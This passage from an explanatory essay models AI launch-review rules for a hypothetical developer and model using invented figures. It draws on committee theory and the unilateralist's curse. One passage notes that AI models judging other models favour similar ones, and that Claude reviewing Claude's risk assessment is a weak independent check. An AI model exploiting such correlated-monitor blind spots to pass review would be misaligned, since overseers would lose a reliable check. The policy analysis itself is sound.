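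In the running example, blocking Tarn when it is safe would forfeit $700 million in benefits. A second veto would then be worthwhile if a dangerous launch would cost more than about $5.7 billion, and a third if it would cost more than about $17 billion. The case for extra vetoes is stronger for open weights, because their release can't be undone.

The answer also depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If one model in 100 were dangerous, the break-even figure for a second veto would rise from about eight to about 42. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) proves more generally that an organisation should have fewer levels of review if the projects it sees are better or if each review costs more. So a rule that imposes three vetoes on every model, including minor updates, would probably block too much.

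### Voting instead of vetoes

The 1988 paper also covers committees that don't need full agreement. If two approvals out of three are enough, the same reviewers release 21.6% of dangerous models and block 2.8% of safe ones, both lower than a single reviewer's rates. This majority rule also does better overall than two or three vetoes unless a dangerous release is more than about 24 times as harmful as a wrongful block, in which case three vetoes do best. Two vetoes are never the best choice if adding a third reviewer requires no extra resources.

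This comparison assumes that reviewers differ only by chance, but real committee members also differ in expertise. If the only member who understands biological weapons objects to Tarn, two colleagues shouldn't be able to outvote that member. A majority vote suits broad judgements that all members are equally able to make.

Reviewers can also work one after another or all at once. In Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, each level examines only the projects that the level below approved, which saves work but takes longer. With three reviewers who need 30 days each, working in sequence could hold up a safe model for 90 days instead of 30. Because most models are safe and pass each stage, the average number of reviews per model would fall only from three to about 2.6 on the numbers above. Delay is expensive for AI developers, so simultaneous review looks better.

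### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The formula m^n is valid only if reviewers' mistakes are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together. The same arithmetic applies to reviewers.

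If Northmoor's board committee and a government agency both rely on a report by Northmoor's own testers, neither will see the danger from an attack the testers never tried. Suppose the second reviewer repeats the first one's judgement half the time and judges independently otherwise. Two vetoes then release 19.5% of dangerous models instead of 9%, and block 14.5% of safe ones instead of 19%. The second veto's benefit and harm both halve, so the break-even figure stays at about eight. But an incomplete report might lead both reviewers to miss the same dangers but not to raise the same objections, because each can still object for its own reasons. If they share only the misses, the second veto blocks as many extra safe models as a fully independent one would but catches half as many extra dangerous ones, so the break-even figure doubles to about 16.

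Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report for their October review. Reviewers who see only the report can catch weak reasoning, but they are much less likely to notice an omitted fact. METR had a better chance of finding omissions in its November review of a different part of the report because it had extensive other confidential data.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. That rule removes one motive for leniency, but it doesn't make evaluators' mistakes independent. A reviewer who owns no shares in Northmoor but sees only Northmoor's tests will miss any problem those tests didn't detect.

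Among drug regulators, a second review rarely starts from fresh evidence. ESMO, a European society of cancer specialists, summarises a study in which the FDA and its European counterpart agreed on 91% to 98% of marketing decisions. That may just mean that both are usually right. But *FDA first to global follow-on*, a study of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through fast routes, found that 19 of 28 later European approvals used the same main trials and differed only in some part of the analysis. If one of those trials was misleading, both agencies relied on it. Repeating a review also took a median of more than a year in Australia, and the reviews that fully matched the FDA's were no faster than the rest.

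Using AI to review AI could make shared mistakes more common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)*, a paper about software that AI models write and test, cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and that a model judging others favours those similar to itself. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude might well find errors in the argument, but it is a weak independent check on whether Claude is safe.

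Reviewers may also take less care because somebody else will check. A committee member may skim the test results because the agency will run its own tests, while the agency examines Tarn less closely because the committee has already approved it. If this raises each reviewer's chance of missing a danger from 30% to 55%, two reviewers with vetoes would still release about 30% of dangerous models, no better than one careful reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz treat the error rates as fixed, though they acknowledge that these rates may depend on how the organisation is set up. Giving each reviewer a different question would help with both problems. The committee could judge whether Northmoor's safeguards work, while the agency tests what Tarn can do without them.

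### Many developers and the unilateralist's curse

Extra vetoes at Northmoor don't stop other developers from launching, so a rule that binds every developer reduces the risk of a dangerous release far more. Suppose Northmoor and four other developers have equally dangerous models, and each would release its own with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41. If Northmoor adds an independent veto that misses 30% of dangers, its own probability of release falls to 0.03, but the chance of at least one release falls only to 0.36. If all five developers add such a veto, that chance falls to 0.14.

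When any one of several developers can launch a model on its own, the one that does is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this happens even if everyone involved wants only the common good. The paper compares it to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

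Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. Developers could share their evidence before deciding. Each could discount its own optimism by asking what it would mean if every other developer had looked at a similar model and held back. They could also defer to the group, for example by majority vote. If three of the five developers had to agree before any of them could launch, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of a dangerous release would fall from 41% to under 1%. However, a vote among those able to act leaves out people who thought the project too dangerous and never developed the ability, as well as everyone else it would affect. Deferring to national law doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

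The curse also works in reverse when any one body can block a decision. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. With enough well-meaning veto holders, one of them will probably be too pessimistic about a good project and block it. A veto holder should therefore ask why nobody else objects. This is good advice for a committee member with vague doubts about Tarn, but not for one who has a test result the others haven't seen.

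Bostrom and colleagues concede that if everyone in the past had deferred to the group, the world might not have been better off. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical blog post, goes further and argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress almost everywhere, citing people who did good by acting alone, such as Harriet Tubman and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that existing institutions often manage the problem. For example, a scientist who finds a promising drug molecule can safely pass it on despite possible side effects, because later testing exists to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three. Since 2016, governments have written rules for AI,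 but few can stop a launch, so his exception still seems to apply.

A commenter on the critical post noted that the argument assumes everyone is acting for the common good. AI developers also want profits and a lead over their rivals, which makes the problem worse by making each developer more likely to launch. If all five developers rely on the same flawed test, they either all miss the danger or all see it, so the chance of at least one release is 10%, down from 41% if their errors were independent. Correlated errors therefore weaken a series of vetoes but make any dangerous release less likely when each developer can launch alone, although all five dangerous models come out if the test fails. Several companies' safety frameworks also let them relax their safeguards once a rival has released a comparable model, so one mistaken launch could lead to others.

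### One launch under four rules

Suppose Northmoor is ready to launch Tarn on 15 June. Its chief executive always decides first, missing a danger 30% of the time and wrongly holding back a safe model 10% of the time. That is generous, since Northmoor would bear only part of the harm. The four rules then work as follows, again with invented numbers:

- Executive alone: Tarn launches on 15 June if the chief executive approves.
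- Internal veto: a board committee takes a week. It reads the same test report, so half the time it repeats the chief executive's judgement.
- Notice with a waiting period: an agency with the same error rates runs its own tests, so its mistakes are independent. It has 30 days but finishes in time only half the time. Otherwise Tarn launches.
- Prior approval: the same agency takes 30 days half the time and 90 days otherwise, and Tarn waits for its answer.

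As in the earlier example of review delays, benefits and harm accrue evenly over a fixed six-month period, so a late launch reduces both. The percentages in the table include this effect.

| Rule | Average delay | Share of a dangerous model's harm that still happens | Share of a safe model's benefit lost | Who has to explain a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive alone | None | 30% | 10% | The chief executive |
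| Internal veto | 7 days | 19% | 18% | The chief executive and the committee |
| Notice with a waiting period | 30 days | 16% | 29% | Northmoor, and the agency for not objecting |
| Prior approval | 60 days | 6% | 46% | The official who approved it, and Northmoor |

The rules also catch different kinds of mistake. Suppose Northmoor's testers find that Tarn can break into hospital networks, but the chief executive thinks the risk is worth taking. The committee has a good chance of stopping this launch, because the evidence is in the report and only the chief executive's judgement is wrong. If the testers never discover the danger, the committee will probably miss it too, but the agency could find it with its own tests. Under notice with a waiting period, those tests help only if the agency finishes them by 15 July.

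If one model in 20 is dangerous, the internal veto is better than the executive alone when a dangerous launch would cost more than about 13 times the total benefit of a safe one. Above about 42 times, prior approval is better than the internal veto. For Tarn, these thresholds are about $9 billion and $29 billion. The waiting period is never the best of the four on these figures, because it takes much longer than the internal veto and catches few additional dangerous models.

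That result depends on the agency being late so often. If it always finished within 30 days, notice with a waiting period and prior approval would have the same results. Under either rule, 7.5% of the harm would still happen and about 33% of the benefit would be lost. Both would then beat the internal veto above about 25 times, or $17 billion, instead of 42 times. Hiring enough testers could therefore matter as much as choosing between the two rules.

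After a disaster, responsibility is clearest when the chief executive decided alone, since nobody else could have stopped the launch. With an internal veto, the chief executive and the committee can blame each other, and outsiders may never learn who argued for what. The waiting period leaves the most room for excuses if the agency ran out of time. Northmoor could say that the agency never objected, and the agency could reply that this didn't amount to approval. Under prior approval, a named official signs off on the decision, but Northmoor could then argue that the government had cleared Tarn.
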